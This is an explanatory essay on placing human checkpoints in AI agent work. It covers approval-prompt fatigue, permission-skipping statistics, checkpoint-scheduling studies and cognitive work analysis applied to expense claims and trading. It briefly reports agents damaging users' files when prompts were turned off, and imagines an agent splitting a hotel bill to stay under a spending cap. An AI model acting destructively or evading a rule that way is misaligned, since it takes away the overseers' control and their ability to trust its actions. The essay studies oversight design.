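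Skipping prompts can also be a sensible way to save time. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from prompts. The median decision with Hossain and colleagues' ledger took 33 seconds, and at that rate 200 prompts would take an hour and fifty minutes. Participants also rated the two interfaces with the most evidence at 43 and 44 on a workload index, compared with 27 for a plain prompt.

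Many users respond to approval prompts by turning them off. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have turned off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the user had allowed the agent to act without prompts, a setting some developers call "YOLO mode". In 31, the prompt was uninformative, and a few reports involved both problems. In one report, the agent asked to run a short installation script. The command looked routine, but approving it authorised whatever code the script contained. This resembles the pilots' worst case, in which the automation does more than the operator expects. The reports cover only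 cases where something went wrong, so they can't show how often review prevents damage.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code don't necessarily take the same care when approving its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. This matters because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving a trace in the finished code.

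Knowing about the danger didn't seem to make developers more careful. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, reported approving actions without close review more often than those who didn't. Heavy users may hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, and the survey can't rule out this explanation. Its sample also doesn't represent developers in general. Still, training people to take prompts seriously seems unlikely to help much on its own.

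Better review tools can also create problems. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Grunde-McLaughlin and others in which an interface helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also increased their false confidence. They also cite Tang and others, who found that overseeing agents that operate a screen helped people avoid manipulative websites but narrowed their attention and increased their mental load.

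### Commands and plans

Claude Code users refuse 3% of permission prompts and 39% of plans, which suggests that the question's level of abstraction matters. A plan describes what the agent will do in terms close to the user's goals. If the plan includes deleting the old login page, a user who wanted to keep that page can object without reading any code. A command describes one operation, and the user has to work out its effects before judging whether they want them.

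The pilots' results fit this explanation. The pilots were better at spotting clearances with the wrong goal than clearances that the automation carried out wrongly. Olson and Sarter had planted both kinds of error, so the pilots' preferences can't explain the difference.

But a refusal rate doesn't measure what share of errors people catch. If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect reviewer would refuse 0.1% of prompts. A reviewer who refuses 3% could be catching every dangerous command or none of them. A refused plan also may not contain an error, since the user may only want a revision.

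Plans and permission prompts also differ in how often they appear, which makes them harder to compare. Claude Code usually presents one plan before the work begins, when the user is already thinking about the task, but it shows dozens of permission prompts while the user is doing something else. If it asked for approval of fifty plans an hour, users might well approve those without reading them carefully.

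In a fair test, half the participants would see a plan that mistakenly includes clearing a customer table, and the other half would see the command that clears it. Both groups would see the same number of harmless requests. Anthropic's figures come from ordinary use, where nobody controlled what users saw. They justify running this experiment, and until it is done they modestly support preferring plans.

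### When should users check?

If people can attend to only a few checkpoints, the timing of those checkpoints matters. For *When Should Users Check?* (2025), Zhou, Roy and colleagues first watched eight people supervise commercial agents on tasks such as planning a trip and turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. On most tasks, participants checked the result only at the end, and seven of the eight disliked doing so.

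Participants usually followed the same four steps. They checked whether the result was right. If it wasn't, they went through the agent's record from the beginning to find the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first mistake and waited while it redid the work from there.

Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that picks the checkpoints with the lowest expected time. It needs the chance that the agent gets each step right and the time that each part of the pattern takes. For any possible next checkpoint, the model adds up:

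1. the time to confirm the work at that checkpoint
2. the expected time to finish the task from there, weighted by the chance that everything since the last check is right
3. for each step where the first error could be, the time to find it, correct it, redo the affected work and finish the task, weighted by the chance that the first error is there

An agent that gets each step of an eight-step shopping task right 87.5% of the time has a 59% chance of getting four steps right in a row and a 34% chance of getting all eight right. The chance that its first error comes at step 3 is 0.875 × 0.875 × 0.125, or about 10%. The algorithm starts at the last step, where there is always a check, and works backwards to find the best next checkpoint from every position.

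Suppose a task has eight steps of 20 seconds each and the agent makes a mistake at step 2. If the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo seven steps, which takes 140 seconds. If the user also checks after step 4, the agent has to redo only three, which takes 60 seconds. If the mistake is at step 8, the agent has to redo only that step either way. The earlier check still shortens the search for the mistake, because the user can start at step 5, but the check itself takes time.

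Zhou and colleagues then tested the model's schedule on 48 people from a university community, who supervised simulated agents that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game. Intermediate checks cut the average task time by 13.5%, from 265 to 229 seconds. They saved about 29% of the time when the error came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but added 4.5% when it came late. Each check also took 38% less time on average, because participants had fewer steps to consider. Of the 48 participants, 39 preferred the intermediate checks.

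The saving would probably be smaller in practice. Every trial in the main comparison contained an error, but the success rates in the model imply that the agent would complete about a third of the tasks without one, and extra checks on those tasks only take time. More capable agents make fewer errors, so checking their work is even less valuable.

The experiment also measured time rather than how many errors people caught, and the model assumes that a user who checks a step always recognises an error. In the first study, the eight participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. Two of those trials involved hotel bookings where it was unclear whether the agent's choice counted as wrong, such as a slightly more expensive hotel with better transport links. Scheduling a check at the right step doesn't determine which choice is correct when the user cares about both price and location.

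People may also resist a sensible schedule of checks. Participants tended to see shopping as trivial and expected few checks, although the agents often failed at it. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions account for losses other than time and require checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent appears to be.

### The case for keeping checkpoints

Anthropic recommends that users still review Claude's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, because its classifier doesn't eliminate risk. The 1,053-tester study gives little reason to think that a tired reviewer would catch what the classifier misses. But an engineer who reviews two production changes in an afternoon, knowing that either could take down the service, works under very different conditions from a tester on the sixtieth prompt.

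Experiments with simulated drones give some support for asking first. Ruff and colleagues found in 2002 that operators controlling several vehicles performed better under management by consent, where the machine waits for approval, than under manual control or management by exception, where the machine acts unless the operator objects. In another simulation, where an operator managed four armed drones, management by exception produced the best results on several measures, but the drones also destroyed friendly targets by mistake more often. Average performance is therefore a poor guide to which checkpoints an organisation can remove if its main concern is rare disasters.

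Some approvals are needed to authorize a decision, whether or not they catch errors. A manager who grants an exception for a hotel bill authorizes the spending, and a classifier that predicted the manager's answer correctly 99% of the time would still lack that authority. The same applies when a user chooses between a cheaper hotel and a more convenient one. A low catch rate in a test of dangerous commands is therefore irrelevant to whether people should make these decisions.

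Accountability is the most common reason for keeping a person involved, and the easiest to misuse. In *Humans in the Loop*, a legal analysis, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) warn of the "MABA-MABA trap", named after the lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better at" that descend from Fitts. Policymakers fall into it when they add a person to make up for something an algorithm does badly. They rarely consider how the person and the algorithm will work together. Someone who judges unusual cases well alone may judge them poorly after a machine has presented two hundred ordinary ones.

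Passi and Singh argue that someone with formal responsibility but no real view of what the agent did can become a "moral crumple zone", better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm. They say organisations should assign oversight only along with the time, training, authority and expertise it requires. By this standard, a developer who clicks through a day's prompts isn't accountable in any useful sense, even if the log records every approval under their name.

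*LATTICE* (2026) proposes an architecture for autonomous operations meant to reserve human review for the actions where accountability matters most. Actions that are irreversible, highly privileged or without a fallback always go to a named operator, even if the planning system reports high confidence. *LATTICE* acknowledges that automation bias and alert fatigue can still undermine the operator's review, so the rule helps only if it selects few enough actions for the operator to examine properly.

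## What can an abstraction hierarchy show about which decisions people should keep?

Some decisions belong to a person because of their role, as a hotel exception belongs to the manager. To place handoffs, a designer has to find these decisions before an agent reaches them. The designer can look for them in the abstraction hierarchy, because it records the criteria that the work has to satisfy, and those criteria often conflict.

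### The five levels

The hierarchy describes the same work domain five times, each time in different terms. *Work Domain Analysis* (Naikar, Hopcroft and Moylan, 2005) explains it using a family home as an example. The table shows some of the paper's entries beside possible entries for a company's expense claims.

| Level | Rasmussen's older name | What it holds | A home | Expense claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
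| Functional purposes | Functional purpose | Why the system exists, and the limits that its surroundings impose | Shelter, wellbeing, residential laws | Repaying staff for work travel, tax law |
| Values and priority measures | Abstract function | Criteria for judging progress and dividing resources | Income above expenses by a set amount, chores below a set number of hours, privacy | Spending within the project's budget, hotels under the nightly cap, staff not left out of pocket, equal treatment |
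| Purpose-related functions | Generalised function | What the system has to do to meet its purposes | Meals, rest, housework | Recording costs, checking claims, granting exceptions, paying |
| Object-related functions | Physical function | What the objects can and can't do | Heating, washing, storing | Storing receipts, comparing a bill with the cap, transferring money |
| Physical objects | Physical form | The objects and their layout | Rooms, stove, dishwasher | Receipts, claim records, the policy file, the project's account |

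Naikar and colleagues call the fourth level "object-related processes". In software, the objects at the bottom are mostly files, records and accounts.

The top three levels cover the reasons for the work and the bottom two cover the resources for doing it. "Boiling pasta" is only an instance of "cooking", though beginners often mistakenly put it one level below. The hierarchy lists categories, so a small model can cover many situations, including some that nobody has met yet.

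The second level matters most for handoffs because people use its criteria to judge how well the system is meeting its purposes and to decide which functions get money, time or staff. For example, a household that wants its income to exceed its expenses by $500 a week may be able to afford a cleaner only if the family does all the repairs itself.

### Reading the links

Links between neighbouring levels connect means with ends. An analyst picks any entry as the "what", then looks up a level for the "why" and down a level for the "how". If the "what" is granting exceptions, the "why" is to avoid leaving staff out of pocket when every hotel in town costs more than the cap, and the "how" is comparing the bill with the cap and storing the manager's answer. The analyst can then move down a level and ask why the system compares bills with the cap, and so on through the model.

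The links in an abstraction hierarchy connect means to ends, not one step to the next. A model of a home includes the fireplace as a means of keeping warm, but not the action of going down to the basement to light it.

Most entries have several links in each direction. A household can cook meals with a stove, a microwave or an oven, and cooking affects more than one criterion, since it saves money compared with buying a meal but adds to the time spent on chores. An analyst who starts at "cooking" and follows the links upward will find both effects, even if the cook was thinking only about money. Similarly, an exception for a hotel bill helps the traveller, but it uses up the project's budget and may be unfair to a colleague who stayed under the cap.

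Naikar and colleagues point out that most abstraction hierarchy diagrams show only the links that designers built in or that workers used in particular situations, and that workers can create new ones. An agent can also create links between objects and purposes that analysts didn't draw, for example by splitting a hotel bill across two claims to stay under the cap.

### Building the model

Naikar and colleagues divide the analysis into nine steps. In the first five, the analyst settles what the model is for, how much time and money the project has, where the boundaries of the work domain lie, whether physical laws or human rules mostly govern it, and which sources could help. The analyst then drafts the model three times and validates it.

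The analyst writes the first draft from documents and general observation, because interviews take up experts' time. Strategy, policy and budget documents tend to show the top two levels. Training manuals and operating procedures show the functions, and technical manuals show what the objects can do. The analyst then interviews experts or asks them to walk through their work, choosing executives for the top levels, team leaders for the middle and technicians for the bottom.

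In an interview, the analyst asks "how" and "why" about whatever the person mentions. Someone who boiled pasta last night might say that she chose it because she got home late and pasta is quick, and that she cooked it in a pot on the stove. The analyst sorts her answer into a function (cooking), a criterion (time) and objects (the pot and the stove). The analyst then records in a glossary what each short entry means and why they put it there.

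Experts don't always describe their own criteria accurately. In a long-established workplace, people may follow routines without thinking about the reasons for them, or give reasons that differ from the designers' original ones. Documents can mislead too, because they tend to describe how the work should go. A travel policy might state that nobody may exceed the cap, although managers waive it every year during the trade fair. Naikar and colleagues pass on advice to interview more than one expert at a time, because their arguments can reveal things that none of them would have mentioned alone. Those arguments may be the most useful part of the interview for an analyst looking for conflicting values.

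### From conflicting values to a decision

The argument for using the hierarchy to place handoffs is that it can show which actions serve one value at the expense of another. The analyst finds these actions by following each function up to the values it affects. Somebody has to decide how much of one value to give up for the other, and that choice commits the organisation to a priority. The agent should therefore hand the decision to someone with the authority to set that priority.

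Naikar and colleagues argued in 2005 that without the many links between levels of the hierarchy, the system's work would be entirely predetermined and would need no human decision-making. At the time, software mostly handled stable, routine conditions and people handled whatever called for improvisation, so a decision usually needed a person. An AI agent can now compare options and choose between them, so the links still show that a decision is needed but no longer show who should make it. The hierarchy was never meant to settle that, because cognitive work analysis leaves the division of work to a later phase.

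The number of conflicts also depends on how the analyst words the criteria. Naikar and colleagues contrast a target of saving $500 a week with the aim of minimising expenses. A family that has met the target can spend the rest freely, but every purchase counts against the aim of minimising expenses. Similarly, if a company wants to minimise hotel costs, every booking trades cost against comfort, and an agent that handed over every trade-off would ask about every room. With a $200 cap, only rooms above that price raise a conflict. Designers should therefore express criteria as limits where they can, and have the agent stop when it can satisfy one criterion only by breaking the limit on another.

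Even then, a person may already have made the trade-off, although the conflict remains in the model. If the finance department has decided that staff may exceed the cap by 20% during the trade fair, an agent that applies this rule to a $240 bill isn't setting a priority.

Other decisions need a person even though no values conflict. In the "cancel my job" case, the agent didn't know which job the user meant. A hierarchy of the computing cluster would show that several people's work depends on it, which is a reason to be careful, but it wouldn't show that the request was ambiguous. Conflicting values are a useful sign that a decision may need a person, but a designer who relied on them alone would miss decisions like this one and hand over others unnecessarily.

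### Competence and authority

A person might keep a decision because they would make it better than the agent would, or because they have the authority to make it. A conflict of values doesn't show that either reason applies.

The agent may well be more competent than a person at making these decisions. An agent that has read every claim from the past year can treat similar cases alike more easily than a manager who remembers only a few. *Augmented Cognition Requires a Psychologically Sound Human Role* goes further and argues that people aren't suited to supervising AI, evaluating its recommendations or bearing responsibility for them, because such a system processes more data than a person can, using a model the person doesn't understand.

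This objection is strongest for work such as running an electricity grid, where a recommendation may depend on thousands of measurements. It is weaker for the hotel bill, where the manager needs only the receipt, the cap, the budget and the traveller's reason. How well people decide also depends on the conditions they work in, as the low catch rates of tired reviewers suggest. To find out who decides better, an organisation has to compare people's and agents' decisions on the same cases. The hierarchy can help it choose what to measure, since a fair comparison should cover every value the decision affects.

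Authority comes from laws, policies and roles. A new manager with poor judgment can still grant an exception that an experienced accountant in another department can't. Similarly, an agent may be good enough to do a task but still not be the right one to make the decision.

People with authority can delegate it, so authority justifies fewer handoffs than it otherwise would. A manager who sees that the agent handles small exceptions sensibly might let it approve anything up to $50 over the cap. The manager no longer decides each of those cases, but still sets the limit and is responsible for the results. Some of the decisions people should keep are about rules like this one, which a person can make once, without hurry, and with far more attention than an approval prompt usually gets.

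Delegation has to be explicit, though. In *Human Authority in the Age of Intelligent Systems*, Chirgwin describes the erosion of people's authority to decide as an under-recognised risk of bringing intelligent systems into high-risk industries. If a company never states whether its agent may waive the cap, staff may treat the agent's answer as final, and the manager may not know there was a decision to make.

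The hierarchy can also help identify who should receive a decision, if the analyst models the groups involved. Naikar and colleagues describe a study by Burns and Vicente of the design of a nuclear control room. An ergonomist saw a console as a workspace that had to be comfortable, while a structural engineer saw it as furniture that had to be strong. The groups had very different objectives at the top of the hierarchy but shared many objects at the bottom. A change by one group could force the others to change their designs.

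An expense claim is a shared object of this kind. The traveller wants the money back, the project leader wants to protect the budget, and the finance department wants to apply the rules evenly. If an agent asks the traveller whether to claim the full amount, it is asking the person with the most to gain. The model can show this conflict of interest, but the company still has to decide whose view prevails.

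### Decision points and responsibility points

In *Function Allocation for Responsible Artificial Intelligence*, Waterson, Baber and colleagues (2025) have begun to use cognitive work analysis on almost exactly this problem. They start from a description of the whole system and look for where responsibility for the consequences of actions might lie. They argue that, as well as allocating functions, an analyst should identify decision points, where agents have a choice of action, and responsibility points, where agents identify the consequences of their decisions.

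For the rejected hotel bill, the decision point is where the agent can either claim up to the cap or ask for an exception. The responsibility point is where someone works out that an exception would leave the project without enough money for its last trip. If the agent makes the choice and the manager learns about the budget only at the end of the month, the two points are far apart and the manager can no longer change the outcome.

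Decision points alone would make a poor rule for handoffs, because an agent has a choice of action at nearly every step, including choices nobody needs to approve, such as which receipt to read first. The responsibility point narrows these to choices whose consequences somebody has to recognise and answer for. A sensible handoff would combine the two, so the person who will answer for the result sees the likely consequences while the choice is still open. Waterson and colleagues illustrate their proposal with example experiments and list open questions, so it is better to treat it as a way of describing the problem than as a tested procedure.

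In *Cognitive Work Analysis and Allocation of Responsibility (AoR) in AI Systems*, Baber, Salmon and Waterson (2026) apply the approach to highway maintenance, where an AI system produces the schedule. They assume that nobody can give responsibility to the AI, so designers have to build human oversight into the organisation around it.

They found that the AI belongs at the two levels of functions, not at the bottom of the hierarchy with the tools. A tool such as a wall planner supports a person who draws up the schedule, but the AI does the scheduling itself and so influences the system's values. For example, moving repairs from weekday afternoons to Sunday nights would reduce traffic jams but leave crews working in the dark. A person or AI that writes such a schedule makes that trade-off, even if the aim was only to fit in all the repairs.

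The AI therefore takes over some work but also creates work for people. Baber and colleagues suggest that staff who manage road traffic might also have to cover maintenance scheduling, or that highway engineers might need a new role to work with the AI and confirm its schedule. Either change could require more coordination with everyone else. A company that counts only the hours the AI saves on scheduling will miss this added work.

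The engineer who confirms the schedule is acting as an approval checkpoint, with all the familiar weaknesses of one. By the time the engineer sees the schedule, the AI has traded traffic against crew safety dozens of times, and the timetable may not show where. The hierarchy can partly remedy this because it lists the values that the scheduling affects. The AI could present two or three schedules with their effects on each value, and the engineer could choose between them. Only an experiment can show whether engineers would then choose well.

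### Is the agent part of the model?

The highway case includes the AI in the hierarchy, but analysts are supposed to describe a work domain independently of any worker. Some analysts have taken Vicente to mean that people and automation should be left out of the model altogether.

Naikar and colleagues disagree, and note that Rasmussen and Vicente both put categories of staff in some of their own models. They would include people and automation because a controller may also be controlled by another person, as when a supervisor controls staff who control machines, and because workers have to reason about what their colleagues and machines can do. The model should record which people and machines are available and their capabilities and limits, but not how they behave in particular situations.

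Mazaeva and Bisantz tested this idea on an automatic camera in *On the representation of automation using a work domain analysis* (2007). They modelled the camera and its automated components as separate systems, each with its own abstraction hierarchy. They also analysed the camera with a decision ladder, the more usual way to handle automation in cognitive work analysis.

The abstraction hierarchy showed which parts of the automation controlled the camera and how they supported its functions and purposes, while the decision ladder showed how the camera's automatic actions alternated with the user's. Suppose a photographer wants a waterfall to look blurred, but the camera keeps setting a fast shutter speed. To correct it, she needs to know that the automation controls the shutter, what it is designed to achieve, and when she can step in. Mazaeva and Bisantz concluded that analyzing the control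 tasks alone would leave out information that users need.

Zhang and Lintern (2024), in *Work domain modeling of human-automation interaction for in-vehicle automation*, first built a hierarchy for a car with a human driver. Its values were safety, productivity and efficiency, the three benefits that people most often expect from automated cars. They then added the automation for a car that steers and controls its speed while the driver monitors it, and finally the automation for a car that does all the driving under set conditions.

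Zhang and Lintern followed the hierarchy's links upward and found that partial automation did not improve efficiency. It did not improve productivity either, because the driver still had to pay attention. Its effect on safety was uncertain, and it gave the driver new work, such as managing the automation's modes and learning its limits from the manual. The more automated car freed its occupant to do other things, but after examining two accidents, they marked its support for safety as questionable.

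The layered model also revealed a weakness in the handoff. When heavy snow hides lane markings from the car's sensors, the car needs the driver to take over. But the snow hides the markings from the driver too, and may make the road icy just when the driver has lost the feel of the car. Four accidents with partial automation involved a related problem, in which the sensors missed an object ahead and the driver wasn't watching the road. Zhang and Lintern filled in many of the model's links from their own knowledge and mapped the accidents onto it after it was finished, so the exercise doesn't show that analysts would have foreseen the accidents.

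It seems better to model the work without the agent and then add it than to choose between putting the agent inside or outside the model. For expense claims, the first model keeps the company's values separate from what the agent is good at. Adding the agent, with its permissions and limits, then lets the designer see which values it affects, which tasks it creates and whether the person who receives a handoff depends on the same information as the agent. If the agent can't read a faded receipt, a manager who sees only the agent's scan probably can't either.

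### Work governed by intentions and rules

Rasmussen first developed the five levels for process control and manufacturing. In a power plant, water boils at a given temperature and pressure whatever the operators want, so an analyst can rely on the links between the plant's parts and its purposes. Such physical laws are causal constraints. Intentional constraints come from policies, conventions and people's aims, and people can reinterpret, change or ignore them.

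As Naikar and colleagues summarise, Rasmussen and his colleagues placed workplaces on a scale between the two. Industrial plants are at the causal end, followed by mechanised factories. Hospitals and offices are in the middle, where managers set policies and staff decide the details based on the situation and their own judgment. Universities come next, because people there pursue their own objectives within broad institutional limits. Systems for casual users, such as public websites, are at the far end, where each user decides what matters at the moment of use.

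Much of the work companies give to agents is office work, so its constraints are mostly intentional. A link from "granting exceptions" to "equal treatment" holds only as long as managers care about equal treatment. The analyst can't check the link against a law of physics, and a new finance director could quickly change it.

Analysts have used the abstraction hierarchy for hospitals, libraries and military command. Rasmussen's newer names for its levels fit offices better than terms like "physical function". Naikar and colleagues also recommend using the workplace's own vocabulary, because experts may not accept a model written in generic terms. Since physical laws explain little about an office, analysts work from the top down, starting with the office's policies, plans and legislation.

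Boundaries are harder to draw in such systems because so much outside them affects what happens inside. Naikar and colleagues advise putting the boundary where the links are weakest and making the model as broad as is practical. An analyst who modelled only the finance department would miss the client who pays for the travel and has a stricter cap.

In one respect, handoffs are easier to place in intentional domains such as offices, because offices often have rules about who may decide what. An analyst can record those rules with the other constraints, for example by specifying in the entry for exceptions that only a manager may grant one. A model of only boilers and pumps doesn't show who has authority over them.

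The method is less helpful for personal assistants. Someone who asks an agent to book a hotel resembles the casual user, for whom Rasmussen and his colleagues thought an analyst could build a hierarchy only in very general terms. The analyst can list price, comfort and location as values but can't know which matters most to this traveller on this trip. A company can write down its priorities before the agent starts work, but a private user may not have settled theirs until the agent shows them a cheap room by the airport and a more expensive one in town.

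## What can a decision ladder show about the step at which to hand over?

A decision ladder sets out the steps of a decision in order, from noticing a signal to acting on it. An abstraction hierarchy, which has no such order, can show a designer that a hotel exception trades the traveller's money against the project's budget, but not when an agent filing the claim will make that trade.

### Up one side and down the other

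Rasmussen (1976), in *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, derived the ladder partly from recordings of power-station operators thinking aloud as they started up their plants. The operators mostly stated what they now knew, such as the plant's condition or what had to happen next, and rarely mentioned an instrument reading or weighed options. Rasmussen called these statements "states of knowledge" and arranged them in the order a novice would have to reach them. One leg of the ladder goes up from a signal to an understanding of the situation, and the other comes down from a goal to an action.

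The ladder keeps activities apart from their results. In the diagrams, boxes stand for information-processing steps and ovals for the states of knowledge that those steps produce. The rejected hotel bill would go up and down like this:

| Step (box) | What it settles | State of knowledge (oval) | The hotel bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Whether anything needs attention | Alert | The claim comes back marked "rejected" |
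| Observe | What is going on | Set of observations | The bill is $240, the cap is $200 and there is no exception on file |
| Identify | What lies behind it | System state | The claim breaks the cap because the cheaper hotels were full |
| Interpret | What the effects are | Consequences, and any ambiguity about them | Either the traveller loses $40 or the project does |
| Evaluate | Which goal should win | Chosen goal and target state | The traveller should get the full amount, with an exception on file |
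| Define task | What has to change | Task | Get an exception |
| Formulate procedure | How to change it | Procedure | Write to the manager with the receipt, then resubmit |
| Execute | Nothing further | None, because the ladder ends in an action | Send the message |

At the top of the ladder, a person may repeat the steps several times, because working out what they would have to give up for a goal can change which goal seems worth pursuing. The values in the abstraction hierarchy matter most here. Rasmussen and Goodstein (1987) connected the ladder to the hierarchy in *Decision Support in Supervisory Control of High-Risk Industrial Systems*. The decision maker turns data about physical objects into a judgment about functions and purposes on the way up the ladder, then works from purposes back to the available equipment on the way down.

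In a handoff, one partner passes the other a state of knowledge, so Rasmussen and Goodstein expected people and computers to switch over at the ladder's ovals rather than its boxes. If an agent hands over the hotel bill at "alert", the manager has to find everything out. At "system state", the manager receives a diagnosis and has to judge what to do about it. At "procedure", the manager receives a finished draft. An organisation could call all three handoffs "human review", but they leave the manager with very different amounts of work.

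### Shunts and leaps

Novices work through every step of the ladder, as do experts in unfamiliar situations. Otherwise, experts take shortcuts, which Rasmussen divided into two kinds.

A shunt runs from an activity to a state of knowledge further along the ladder than the usual one. For example, an accounts clerk glances at the rejected claim and sees that it needs an exception, without separately noting the amount, the cap and the reason. A leap runs from one state of knowledge to another by association, with no activity between them. When the clerk hears that the trade fair filled the hotels, the clerk immediately thinks of the exception form, because the form has followed this news every spring.

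Skilled people also enter the ladder partway along, and they can move from right to left, as Naikar (2010) points out in *A Comparison of the Decision Ladder Template and the Recognition-Primed Decision Model*. A clerk who already knows that the claim needs an exception may go back to look for the receipt. Analysts find such routes by asking people how they handled particular events. For example, *Leaps and shunts* uses interviews with six airline pilots to draw a ladder for an aircraft engine oil leak, with the aim of designing a decision aid.

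Shortcuts let people handle far more information than they could if they reasoned through every step. They also cause trouble when an unfamiliar situation looks familiar. The electronics technicians Rasmussen studied stuck to their usual search routines even when some thought about the evidence would have led them to the fault sooner. Rasmussen and Goodstein wanted displays that would first alert experienced operators to the risk of a hasty response and then support them through the full sequence of steps.

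For handoffs, the important shortcuts are those that skip the top of the ladder. An agent that goes straight from "over the cap" to "claim $200" puts the budget ahead of the traveller without comparing the two goals. That is fine if the finance department set this priority, but if the agent learned the shortcut from old claims, perhaps nobody did. A designer can therefore check who, if anyone, set the priority behind each shortcut.

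### Skills, rules and knowledge

In 1983, Rasmussen set out three levels of human performance, which Naikar traces as routes on the ladder. Skill-based behaviour is practised and automatic, like a driver correcting the steering in a gust of wind, and goes directly from activation to execution. In rule-based behaviour, a person recognises a situation and applies a stored rule or procedure, taking a shortcut across the middle of the ladder. When no rule fits, knowledge-based behaviour begins, and the person follows the whole ladder, reasoning from an understanding of the system and an explicit goal.

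Filing one expense claim can involve skill, rules and knowledge. Typing the amounts into the form is mostly skill, and checking them against the cap means following rules. It takes knowledge to work out what to claim when the hotel went bankrupt mid-stay and issued two conflicting receipts.

In *Man versus Machine or Man + Machine*, Cummings (2014) turned Rasmussen's three levels into a scheme for function allocation, intended for engineers with no training in psychology. She added a fourth level, expertise, which people gain by using their knowledge under very different conditions, and ordered all four by increasing uncertainty.

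| Behaviour | Example from flying | Cummings's advice |
|---|---|---|
| Skill-based | Keeping the aircraft at a set height, heading and speed | The best candidate for automation, if the sensors are reliable |
| Rule-based | Finding and following the right procedure when an engine light comes on | A possible candidate, if the rules are well established and tested |
| Knowledge-based | Deciding in 2009 to land an airliner on the Hudson River instead of trying for an airport | Automation can organise, filter and combine the data |
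| Expertise | Judging a new emergency after handling many different failures | People reason better, with automation as a teammate |

Cummings favoured people for decisions made under uncertainty because planning algorithms are brittle and consider only the variables their designers thought to include. For example, a route planner with no information about an accident will send a driver into the queue. She argued that an experienced person can use judgment in such conditions to reach a good-enough decision quickly. She cited a study of one operator running several search robots, in which letting the operator coach the automation produced results up to 50% better than leaving the automation alone.

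Later schemes keep much of this reasoning. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (Irons, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) gives criteria for whether an AI system should do a task, support a person's decision or work through it with them. It cites Cummings, among others, for the view that greater uncertainty gives more reason to keep a person involved. *Do We Have the Knowledge We Need* (Marx, Maia Avelino and colleagues, 2026) uses Rasmussen's three levels to judge how routine a problem is, and also considers how severe the consequences are, how clear the goals are and how many solutions are possible. Under this scheme, an AI system would inspect the paint on familiar car parts by itself but share the choice of a new factory site with people.

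### What language models change

Cummings wrote that knowledge-based reasoning was outside the reach of computers "for now" and that progress was slow. Her example of the state of the art was an algorithm that recognised cats in unlabelled pictures with 15.8% accuracy. Language-model agents now do much knowledge-based work. For example, an agent can investigate why an unfamiliar program fails its tests, form an explanation and write a fix without a stored procedure for that fault. A designer can therefore no longer keep a task for people just because it is knowledge-based.

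The advice to keep people where uncertainty is high is better, but it should be limited to uncertainty that a person can resolve and the agent can't. Often the agent lacks a fact that it can look up faster than anyone could tell it, so asking a person wastes their time. In other cases only the person has the fact, as when a user says "cancel my job" and has three jobs running. Sometimes everybody has all the facts, but nobody has decided which goal should take priority. The last two are good reasons to hand over, and a more capable model doesn't remove them.

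People don't necessarily decide well just because a situation is uncertain. Cummings described the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which icing made the speed sensors unreliable and the pilots couldn't cope because they lacked the relevant knowledge or expertise. Her account also implies that if people become experts by handling uncertain situations, they will have fewer chances to become experts as agents take over more of the work.

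One of her questions for engineers is whether the sensors can supply all the necessary data reliably enough. It applies almost unchanged to agents, whose sensors are their tools. If a file search returns the first 50 of 400 matches without a warning, the agent may reason well and still reach a wrong conclusion, with no indication that the conclusion is uncertain.

### Two trading systems on both models

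Allocating whole tasks by type of behaviour hides what happens when the automation can no longer handle a task. *Modeling Automation With Cognitive Work Analysis to Support Human-Automation Coordination* (Li and Burns, 2017) shows this by modelling financial trading step by step, and compares two systems.

In basket trading, which has a low degree of automation, a trader wants to hold many stocks in fixed proportions. An algorithm turns market data into a shortlist and a set of orders, and the trader reviews them before they go to the market. This happens only a few times a day. All the orders should go through together, because price changes between orders upset the proportions.

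The trend-following system is highly automated. Its algorithm tracks prices in real time and buys a stock when its average price over 50 days rises above its average over 200 days, provided another indicator suggests that traders have oversold it. It then places ten rounds of orders for 400 to 800 shares each, and can start again without further instruction. The trader can watch every trade but doesn't have to.

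Li and Burns first built a base abstraction hierarchy for trading that left out the automation, so that one model would serve both systems. The top level contains the purposes of trading, which are to make a profit and to stay within the law and the market's rules. The second level covers values and principles such as balancing gains against losses, trading ethically and the law of supply and demand. The third covers the functions of buying, selling, getting market information and planning strategies. The fourth contains exchanges, accounts and orders, and the fifth contains prices, volumes, costs and times.

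They then shaded every function in the diagram that the automation performs and, for simplicity, gave each function a single owner. In basket trading, the trader owns everything on the top two levels. In trend-following, the algorithm takes over making a profit and balancing gains against losses, while the trader remains responsible for ethics and the law. A designer can see from the shading that the trend-following algorithm makes a trade-off between values that the basket-trading algorithm leaves to the trader.

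To model the steps in order, Li and Burns built a base decision ladder and marked the four stages of automation on it. They then shaded it for each system, once for routine operation and once for a situation that nobody had anticipated:

| Step | Stage | Basket, routine | Basket, unanticipated | Trend, routine | Trend, unanticipated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | Acquiring information | Trader | Software | Software | Software |
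| Observe | Acquiring information | Software | Trader | Software | Trader |
| Identify | Analysing it | Software | Trader | Software | Trader |
| Interpret and evaluate | Selecting a decision | Trader | Trader | Software | Trader |
| Define task | Carrying out the action | Trader | Trader | Software | Trader |
| Formulate procedure | Carrying out the action | Trader | Software | Software | Software |
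| Execute | Carrying out the action | Software | Software | Software | Software |

In routine basket trading, the trader already knows the target proportions, so starts near the top of the ladder's right leg rather than at the bottom left. The trader defines the task and works out the limits on each order, then takes a shortcut back to the bottom of the left leg and feeds market data to the algorithm. The algorithm sorts the data and generates the orders, and the trader interprets them before the software sends them.

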